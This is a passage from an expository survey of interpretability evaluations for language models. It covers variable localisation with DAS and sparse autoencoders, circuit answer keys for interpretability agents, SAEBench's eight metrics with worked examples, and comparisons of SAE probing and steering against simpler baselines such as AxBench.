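To test whether a method can find a single variable, Mueller and colleagues write down a simple procedure that the model might be following. For two-digit addition, the procedure adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary, and adds the tens digits. They then replace a variable's value with its value from another input, in both the procedure and the model. For example, 17 + 25 has a carry, so replacing it with the zero carry from 30 + 47 changes the procedure's output from 42 to 32. If a method has found where the model represents the carry, making the same replacement there should change the model's output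 to 32 too. The score is the percentage of replacements for which the two outputs match.

For multiple-choice questions, the procedure first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Swapping the position should make the model answer with the letter at the new position, while swapping the letter should make it give the new letter directly. This track also includes the city attributes from RAVEL.

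The SAEs for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 came from other researchers' releases. A mask learned from the outcomes of swaps determined which latents to swap, and neurons were chosen in the same way. This removes one of the disadvantages that SAEs had in RAVEL. The table shows the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Answer position, ARC, Gemma-2 | City's continent, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
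|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 63 (80) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| SAE latents | 54 (70) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 43 (74) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best on most tasks, and SAE latents were generally no better than neurons. SAEs are meant to separate concepts that neurons mix together, so this is serious evidence against using them to locate known variables. DAS's advantage over SAEs is less surprising, because DAS, like Makelov and colleagues' supervised dictionaries, uses labels to find its directions. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as a target for unsupervised methods.

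They did not compare different ways of training SAEs, but the same procedure could be used for that. If one SAE's latents scored higher than another's with equally good masks, they would be better for intervening on these particular variables. But this comparison, like Makelov and colleagues' control test, would not measure how easy the latents are to interpret.

No method found the carry reliably. Results were at chance for Gemma-2, which splits numbers into separate digits, and only slightly encouraging for Llama-3.1. The models may not use a carry at all, or may represent it non-linearly, so a low score is ambiguous unless another method succeeds on the same variable. In the shared task, one team's two methods made significant gains in this track with low-dimensional and non-linear transformations of the activations.

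### Published circuits as answer keys

Researchers have explained several circuits in ordinary language models by hand, and new methods can be tested against those explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received the components of a published circuit, ran experiments on each and described its role. A second model, GPT-5, then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones. The agent did fairly well over six circuits, but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

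The published descriptions can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. When the agent tested the head on 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The original label described the head's role in one task, so this result doesn't refute it outright, but it would be unfair to mark the agent wrong for disagreeing.

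The agent might also be able to answer without using the experimental results. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any results, it listed specific heads and their roles from memory. For other circuits, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone. Performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. But smaller amounts of noise made little difference, and it is hard to tell whether the agent was then using the remaining results or its memory.

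Haklay and colleagues tested whether attention heads in the same group are interchangeable. They swapped weights between two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more similar within groups than between them. The published groupings, which were made by people, scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groupings therefore reflect real similarities between heads, though the groups are far from distinct.

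A published circuit is most useful as a hypothesis with evidence behind it. If a new method's result differs from it, researchers can run an experiment to decide between them, as Haklay and colleagues did with the previous-token head. Counting every difference as an error would penalise methods that improve on the original work.

### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

DAS trains its directions to make swaps succeed, and the benchmarks score it on the same criterion. Testing on new cities rules out directions that work only for the training cities, but a direction could still pass by changing the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

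Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for Asian cities and −1 for European ones, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0 in normal use, but setting it to 1 would make the model answer "Asia", and setting it to −1 would make it answer "Europe". The model normally gets the continent from a different component. Copying either entry alone from Tokyo to Paris doesn't change the answer. But a swap along the diagonal between the two entries changes Paris's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers "Asia". The same diagonal works for every pair of cities, so DAS could choose it and get a perfect score without finding the variable the model uses.

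Each half of the swapped activation comes from a real run, but the combination (0, 1) never occurs naturally, so checking whether edited activations resemble normal ones would help catch such cases. Swapping the supposed variable's directions and the rest of the activation separately would also help, because swapping the rest should not change the answer if DAS has found the only route.

A successful swap can also be uninformative when it copies the whole activation. In MIB, replacing the whole activation at the best layer changed the answer letter as predicted in 99% to 100% of cases. By that layer, the activation already contains the model's choice, so copying all of it copies the choice too. Success is more informative when the swap is small and the method has to keep another variable unchanged, as when it separates the answer's position from its letter.

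The weak results for the carry show that DAS can't always produce the outcome a researcher asks for. But the more freedom a method has to transform the activations, the more likely it is to construct a variable instead of finding one. This makes the shared task's gains from non-linear methods hard to interpret. Networks with known circuits could help researchers tell whether a method has found a variable or constructed it. Gupta and colleagues suggest assigning a program's steps to particular directions instead of whole attention heads, which would let researchers check directly whether DAS or an SAE finds those directions.

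## SAEBench: eight measurements on more than 200 autoencoders

Most of the tests described so far used artificial data or specialised models, or compared SAEs with other methods instead of with each other. Someone deciding how to train an SAE for an ordinary language model needs to compare many SAEs that differ in one training choice at a time. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench for this purpose. It applies eight measurements to more than 200 SAEs, which other researchers can download and use as baselines.

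### The suite and the eight measurements

The suite covers seven designs: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, p-annealed and Matryoshka. The researchers trained each design on one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M. For each layer, they used widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and six target L0 values at each width (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640), which makes 252 combinations in total. Designs that control L0 through a penalty met the targets only approximately.

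The researchers trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in the data can't explain a gap between two designs. The wider SAEs did use more computation per token. Using one fixed order also doesn't show how much a score would change if the researchers retrained the same SAE with a new seed.

Two of the eight measurements, the automated interpretability score and a version of RAVEL, are already familiar. The other six are loss recovered, k-sparse probing, feature absorption, unlearning, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Running all eight on one SAE takes about two hours on a single consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of preparation that can be reused for later SAEs.

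### Loss recovered

Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The score is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is 9.8/10, or 0.98.

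Zeroing the activation makes the model's predictions so poor that an SAE can noticeably damage the model and still score close to 1, so small differences near 1 can matter. An SAE with a perfect score could still have meaningless latents, as the lookup table showed.

### k-sparse probing

This test measures whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept that people have labelled. To test for French, a program averages each latent's firing strength over the tokens of each text. It finds the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between French texts and the others, trains a classifier on those latents alone, and measures its accuracy on new texts. Karvonen and colleagues used 35 tasks, covering professions, product categories, sentiment, human languages, programming languages and news topics. They tried $k = 1$, 2 and 5, but concentrated on 1 because a concept with its own latent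 is easiest for people to work with.

All the SAEs did much better than a classifier that used entries of the activation directly, which was right 65% of the time. But their scores fell in a narrow range, so the test rarely distinguished between designs, widths or values of L0. The documentation for *SAE Bench*, the accompanying software, lists a second version of the test that the developers added later. It has 113 tasks, according to Chanin.

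A high score also doesn't require a latent for the exact concept. A latent that fires on French articles such as "le" and "la" would miss most French words, but its average strength over a whole passage would still identify French texts very well.

### The absorption score

Karvonen and colleagues adapted their absorption test from the first-letter experiments that Chanin and colleagues ran on Gemma-2-2B. For the letter S, it works as follows:

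1. Train a probe on the model's activations to recognise tokens that start with S. The probe's direction, $p$, stands in for the model's own "starts with S" feature.
2. Find the latent that best recognises these tokens. Add a second latent if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, then a third, and so on. These are the main latents. Allowing several avoids penalising an SAE that has, for instance, separate latents for capital and small S.
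3. For each test token that the probe classifies correctly, calculate how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. A latent with strength $h_i$ and direction $d_i$ contributes $c_i = h_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$.
4. If the main latents contribute less than the activation's full extent along $p$, look for other latents with positive contributions, and calculate

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{\text{other}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{other}} c_i + \sum_{\text{main}} c_i}$$

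Suppose the activation for "short" extends 10 units along the probe's direction. If the main latent contributes 6 and a latent for "short" contributes 2, the absorption is 2/8, or 0.25. If the main latent is inactive and the "short" latent contributes 8, the absorption is 1. If the main latent contributes all 10, the absorption is 0. The final score is the average over all tokens and letters. Karvonen and colleagues subtract this score from 1 in their charts so that higher is better.

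The original test also required that ablating the absorbing latent affect the model's spelling. That only works in early and middle layers. By later layers, the model has copied the spelling information to another token, so ablating a latent at the original token has no effect. Dropping the requirement makes the test usable at every layer, but a high absorption score no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed information.

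The final version is also more inclusive than the first. In the write-up of their December 2024 release, Karvonen and colleagues counted a latent as absorbing only if it supplied at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction. The later settings have no minimum, so they detect cases where several latents share the absorbed feature, which the researchers had seen when inspecting SAEs by hand. However, they can also count latents that overlap slightly with the probe's direction by chance.

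One early result shows how a training fault can produce a misleadingly good score. In the December release, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer designs. After the researchers improved their ReLU training, these SAEs had the most absorption of all. They think the ReLU SAEs scored well at first because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never fired.

### Unlearning

The unlearning test measures whether suppressing some latents can remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while leaving its other knowledge intact. A program discards latents that fire too often on Wikipedia articles, then selects the 10 or 20 remaining latents that fire most often on biology texts. Whenever one of these latents fires, the program replaces its strength with a large negative number.

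The model then answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and others about history, geography, computer science and ageing. The test uses only questions that the unmodified model gets right whatever the order of the options. The program tries 16 combinations of settings and keeps those that leave accuracy on the other subjects above 99%. The SAE's result is the lowest biology accuracy among the remaining combinations.

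Karvonen and colleagues had to rely on one set of biology questions because Gemma-2-2B did too poorly on most other unlearning tests. Choosing the best of 16 settings also favours lucky results. Setting the selected latents to a large negative value can disrupt the model's answers even when those latents hold only part of the knowledge, so successful unlearning doesn't show that the SAE has concentrated knowledge of the subject in a few latents.

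### Spurious correlation removal, worked through

Setting latents to zero is a stricter test of whether a few latents contain a whole concept, because any relevant latent that isn't zeroed still carries it. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) uses this ablation to repair a biased classifier. It automates SHIFT, a method introduced by Marks and colleagues in 2024, in which a person reviews the latents that influence a classifier and removes those that seem irrelevant to its task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into a score in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*.

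Take a collection of short biographies labelled by profession and gender. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. It can succeed by recognising the profession, the gender or both.
2. Test it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.
3. Train a separate probe to recognise gender, and score each latent by how much it contributes to that probe. The score multiplies the latent's contribution per unit of strength by the difference in its average strength between men's and women's biographies.
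4. Set the latents with the highest scores to zero. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.
5. Test the original classifier again, without retraining it.

In half of the balanced set (the female professors and the male nurses), profession and gender point to opposite answers. Each prediction the classifier makes for these people matches one label and contradicts the other, so its accuracies for profession and gender can't average more than 75%. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment with Pythia-70M, a biased classifier came close to this limit. The table gives its accuracy before ablation and the best results after ablation with any of their SAEs.

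| | Matches profession | Matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 72% | 77% |
| After ablation | 91% | 52% |

With the gender latents removed, the classifier's answers matched gender barely more often than chance, and it was right about profession much more often. The SCR score expresses this improvement as a share of the largest possible one:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

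Here $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the accuracies for profession before and after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession, without the bias. If $A_{\text{oracle}}$ were 95%, the score would be (91 − 72)/(95 − 72), or about 0.83.

An SAE can lose points in two ways. If it spreads gender over a hundred latents, removing twenty leaves the classifier with enough information to keep using gender. If one latent represents "female nurse", removing it also removes information about profession. SAEBench repeats the test on four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. For the product categories, the unwanted signal is whether a review is positive. SAEBench removes between 5 and 500 latents, and the main results use 20, few enough for a person to reasonably inspect.

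The score also depends on how the researchers train the biased classifier. In the 2024 experiments, the classifiers for Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on profession, and with a large batch size (the number of examples per training step) they almost ignored gender. Removing gender can't improve a classifier that doesn't use it, so the researchers chose a small batch size, which made the classifiers rely more evenly on profession and gender.

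SAEBench leaves out one part of SHIFT, the judgement of whether each latent is relevant. The 2024 study used a language model for this, and scores with and without its judgement correlated at 0.81. Omitting this step saves time and money, but an SAE can then score well with latents that no person would recognise as related to gender.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs data in which two labels can be made to coincide. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with any collection of texts sorted into several classes. SAEBench uses five professions and five product categories. For each class, a program trains a probe, finds the latents that contribute most to it, sets them to zero and measures the effect on every probe. If $A_j$ is the normal accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after ablating the latents for class $i$, then

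$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

Karvonen and colleagues print the subtractions in the reverse order, which would make good scores negative, but Chanin's description of the metric matches the form above.

Suppose ablating the latents for "accountant" lowers the accountant probe's accuracy from 95% to 70% and the other four probes' accuracy by 3 points on average. The score for that class is 0.25 − 0.03, or 0.22. Latents that lowered all five probes' accuracy equally would score zero.

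### Results by design

The clearest results come from the widest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues report that, within the usual range of L0, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, k-sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. They report an advantage of 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. In their online summary, they describe Matryoshka SAEs as only "near best" on probing, so the lead on that metric is marginal.

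Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse. With L0 below 100, the ranking on loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealed and ReLU. A researcher choosing by reconstruction would therefore have ranked the Matryoshka SAE fifth. Gated SAEs also beat p-annealed SAEs on loss recovered but did worse on absorption.

The lead on absorption is unsurprising, because the Matryoshka loss penalises absorption directly. The leads on SCR, TPP and RAVEL are better evidence that the design is useful, because its training does not target biased classifiers or facts about cities. However, these results are not fully independent. SCR and TPP use the same two collections of text, which also supply some of the probing tasks, and less absorption should make it easier to isolate a concept in all of these tests. Chanin's 2026 audit later advised against using SCR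 or TPP at all.

The other newer designs were often hard to tell apart, except on reconstruction. SAEBench therefore gives little evidence that their better reconstruction made them more useful in other ways. They did improve on the original ReLU SAEs, which scored lowest on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL.

ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption on first letters, but with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, they were better than every other design at one-latent probing. This test measures how well a single latent recognises labelled concepts such as professions and languages. Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage at these higher values of L0.

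*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) acknowledges that the design is a strong candidate for large dictionaries but identifies two remaining problems. Training takes more compute because the design uses several reconstructions, and the loss does not ensure that the same useful latents will appear in a new training run or at a different L0.

### Results by width and L0

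The next table summarises how the other two main choices affected the scores on Gemma-2-2B. The width column describes the majority of designs.

| Metric | L0 with the best results | Effect of more latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | High | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Low | Better |
| Absorption | High | Worse |
| k-sparse probing | Moderate | Small or mixed |
| SCR | Moderate | Worse |
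| TPP | High, above 400 | Worse |

Wider SAEs therefore score better on reconstruction and on the descriptions of individual latents, but they are worse at keeping a concept within a few latents. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this happens because wider SAEs split general concepts into more specific ones. For example, if one latent for "female" becomes thirty latents for particular pronouns, names and titles, removing twenty of them no longer removes gender.

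The researchers varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500 to test whether wider dictionaries did worse simply because 20 latents are a smaller fraction of them. Most designs still did worse at the larger width. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR as they grew, and their absorption worsened only slightly. The researchers describe Matryoshka as the only design whose disentanglement improves with width, but according to one of their chart captions, ReLU SAEs also improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though from a much lower starting point.

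Another possibility is that the widest SAEs would benefit from training on more than 500 million tokens, as Karvonen and colleagues note. But they found the same pattern in SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents that Google DeepMind had trained for much longer on two Gemma models. Reconstruction and description scores rose with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. Insufficient training is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

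No value of L0 was best for every task. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. They were surprised that TPP and RAVEL scores were best at values above 400, well outside the 20 to 200 that researchers usually consider. They suggest that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in each latent, making them harder to separate. This may be right, but the same problem should also lower SCR scores, which were best at moderate values.

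Because so many scores depend on L0, comparing two designs at a single setting can be misleading. If a new design has an L0 of 300 and the old one has 60, the new design may score higher on TPP even if its training method is no better. The researchers recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing the whole curves.

Such a comparison may not require full training. Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU SAEs at several stages of training and found that many scores were close to their final values after 50 million of the 500 million tokens. Discussing their announcement, Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs with 16,000 latents on 200 million tokens costs about $1. That is far below Chanin's estimate of over $1,000 for evaluating a design change properly, but it covers only one small training run for each L0 and none of the testing.

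### Results on a smaller model

On Pythia-160M, the designs ranked similarly on reconstruction to how they ranked on Gemma-2-2B, but Matryoshka SAEs no longer had an advantage on SCR. The patterns for TPP, probing and absorption also differed substantially between the two models.

Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents professions, spelling and similar concepts too weakly for these tests to work well. This is plausible, since an SAE can't isolate a concept that the activations barely contain. The biased classifiers may also behave differently between the two models. In the 2024 experiments, classifiers trained on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, while those trained on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, so the same SCR formula could measure the removal of a strong signal in one model and a weak one in the other.

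Neither explanation rules out that Matryoshka SAEs are better only for some models. The researchers can't separate these possibilities with two models that differ in much more than size. They base their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B because it is closer to the models people use, though it is still small by current standards.

Scores also depend on the layer. SAEBench compared the seven designs at one layer of each model, but tested Google DeepMind's SAEs at three. The DeepMind SAEs' probing scores rose in later layers, and their unlearning scores were close to zero at the last layer tested, whatever the width.

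### No combined score

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight results into one number. Someone who wants to read latents may care most about descriptions, while someone who wants to edit a model may care more about whether an edit has side effects. The metrics also differ in scale and noise. The published scores for one of Google DeepMind's SAEs, which Chanin collected to check his own results, show how much the scales differ.

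| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.76 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.88 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.83 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.28 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.39 |

A plain average would give the most influence to whichever metric varied most between SAEs. If probing scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.80 and SCR scores from 0.10 to 0.40, differences in the average would mainly reflect SCR. Rescaling every metric to the same range would avoid this, but it would also amplify the noise in metrics that barely distinguish the SAEs.

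Counting wins has a similar problem, because "best on five of eight" counts every metric equally even though several test closely related abilities. A benchmark with three reconstruction metrics and one disentanglement test could have ranked BatchTopK first using the same SAEs.

### Few labelled concepts, and strong baselines

Probing, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL depend on labelled concepts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such concepts are a small part of what a language model represents, so these metrics examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. Even when $k$ is 5, the 35 probing tasks use at most 175 latents, less than 0.3% of a dictionary of 65,000. Two SAEs could have equally good latents for nurses and French text but differ greatly in the rest of their dictionaries. The automated interpretability score needs no labelled concepts, so its random sample of latents covers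 more of the dictionary.

The researchers also say that other methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. They kept these tasks to cover a wider range of abilities, and regard probing and absorption as diagnostic tests rather than practical uses for an SAE. SCR is closer to a practical use, but automating it removes part of the reason for using an SAE. In the original SHIFT method, a person could notice an unwanted concept by reading the latents. In SAEBench, the program chooses the latents using gender labels it already has. Someone with those labels could often balance the training data instead, and a perfect score of 1 is defined by a classifier trained without the bias.

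A good result on SCR can therefore show that one SAE isolates gender better than another, but it gives little reason to prefer an SAE to a simpler method. Karvonen and colleagues directly measured the gap between SAEs and a non-SAE method on RAVEL. Distributed alignment search with a learned mask scored 0.87. Chanin later obtained about 0.70 with each of two SAEs from Google DeepMind.

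## Probing and steering compared with simpler methods

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, so the SAE that scores best on it could still be less useful than a much simpler method. In 2025, three groups of researchers compared SAEs with simpler methods on the practical tasks of classifying text, steering what a model writes, and detecting harmful requests. SAEs did worse on all three. Later work has narrowed the gap in steering, and some researchers argue that these were the wrong tasks for SAEs.

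### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from easy ones, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text, recorded the activation at the last token and trained probes on these activations. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

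The SAE probes chose latents the same way as SAEBench's k-sparse probing, but used 16 or 128 of them in a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier). The alternatives, which used the whole activation, were logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

An activation has thousands of entries, so a probe trained on a few examples can easily pick up patterns that occur by chance. If a concept has its own latent, an SAE probe has far fewer patterns to choose from, so there was good reason to expect SAEs to help. The researchers therefore made the tasks harder in four ways that should make this advantage matter most.

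| Condition | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | Training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples make up 5% to 95% of the data |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels are corrupted |
| Covariate shift | Test texts differ in kind from training texts, for example by being in another language |

A tool can be worth having even if it wins only occasionally, so average scores alone would be a harsh test. But training many SAE probes and reporting whichever did best on the test data would be too lenient, because one of them would probably win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues' solution, which they call the quiver of arrows, imitates a practitioner choosing between methods:

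1. Train every ordinary method and select the one that does best on validation data.
2. Measure the selected method on separate test data.
3. Repeat both steps with SAE probes among the candidates.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

The scores are AUROCs, so guessing would give 0.5. Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.91 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The practitioner would select the SAE probe, so adding it to the options would lower the test score from 0.91 to 0.88. If the SAE probe had scored 0.85 in validation, the practitioner would have chosen the ordinary probe and the test score would have stayed at 0.91.

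With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it selected SAE probes on up to 40 tasks, but the average score still didn't improve meaningfully. Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resembles the test data, so the researchers couldn't use it to choose a probe. They instead compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression, which did better on average in both conditions.

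In one task under covariate shift, a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. Like the "starts with S" latent that missed "short", it was narrower than its description. The researchers also had a language model rank the latents in three SAE probes by relevance and dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two of the tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the loss therefore came from relevant latents that did not generalise.

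Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added to the baselines a probe that learns which tokens to focus on, the SAE share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

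The study also compared eight SAE designs, using the Gemma-2-2B SAEs from SAEBench. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the downstream tasks people care about. It also acknowledges that probing performance is a limited proxy. Even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a small advantage over ordinary probes, so a tie between two SAEs doesn't mean their dictionaries are equally accurate. SAEBench's second version of k-sparse probing nonetheless uses the study's 113 tasks.

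### AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both probing, which only requires a latent to respond to a concept, and steering, which requires the latent to produce the concept in the model's output. They sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of latents in Google DeepMind's SAEs, so each one had a latent that supposedly represented it.

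For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses containing it, and the researchers paired them with 72 ordinary responses from the model under study. Methods that need labels could train on these examples. The detection test also included texts that use a related word in a different sense. For the concept "financial banks", for example, such a text might mention a river bank. SAEBench's description test doesn't include texts of this kind.

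In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it to include the concept. A language model then gives the response 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: whether it includes the concept ($c$), whether it addresses the instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which counts as zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A response that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge at length but ignores the user's question therefore scores nothing.

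The strength of the push matters because a stronger push always made the model worse at following instructions. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, then used the best strength to score the method on five other instructions.

Difference-in-means, the simplest of the steering methods, averages the activations from texts with the concept, subtracts the average from texts without it, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. SAE steering adds the latent's decoder direction in the same way. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses labelled examples to learn one direction that serves for both detection and steering. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that train a small number of extra parameters. The table gives averages over the four layers, with AUROC for detection and the 0-to-2 score for steering.

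| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Most of the SAEs' shortfall in detection came from the descriptions of their latents. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used labelled examples to pick a latent for each concept, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results. The detection test also seems fairly easy, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

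Better detection did not lead to better steering. The latents chosen with labels steered slightly worse than those chosen by description, and the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A probe's direction only has to separate two sets of activations. It can do this partly by cancelling out unrelated patterns, which doesn't help when someone adds the direction to an activation. RAVEL's test of SAEs also chose latents by detection, so it has the same weakness.

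Prompting has an advantage in this test because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Difference-in-means is a fairer comparison for SAEs because both methods work by adding a single direction. It scored higher than the SAEs in about 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half. However, it needs labelled examples for each concept, while an SAE can supply thousands of directions after one training run.

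### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. They found that in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, many latents in early layers mainly detect patterns in the input, while many in later layers mainly promote particular words in the output. Few latents do both. Amplifying an early-layer latent that fired on the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary", rather than write about primary things. Amplifying a later-layer latent for "hair" led to a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

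To find latents of the second sort, they developed an output score, which takes four steps:

1. Multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word predictions. The 20 tokens with the highest values are those the latent should promote.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
3. Run it again with the latent strongly amplified.
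4. Compare how likely the promoted tokens are in the two runs.

For each run, the researchers take the promoted token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is its rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the latent amplified minus $P$ without. Because the vocabulary is very large, the first factor is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is roughly the increase in probability.

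Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The table compares their results with AxBench's.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means, original | 0.322 | 0.158 |
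| ReFT-r1, original | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench, but part of it appeared before they filtered anything. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or unstable ratings from the language model could explain this part. In their own experiment, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They did not retest the other methods, whose scores might also have risen.

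The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the other methods' averages cover all the concepts. Steering towards a missing concept would require another latent or another method. In a separate sample of latents from all layers, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The results are good evidence that some SAE latents steer well and that a quick test can find them, but they don't show that SAEs match ReFT-r1 across AxBench's full list of concepts.

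Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead replaced the descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired, and looked for a tag that this share could predict. They discarded rare tags and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting.

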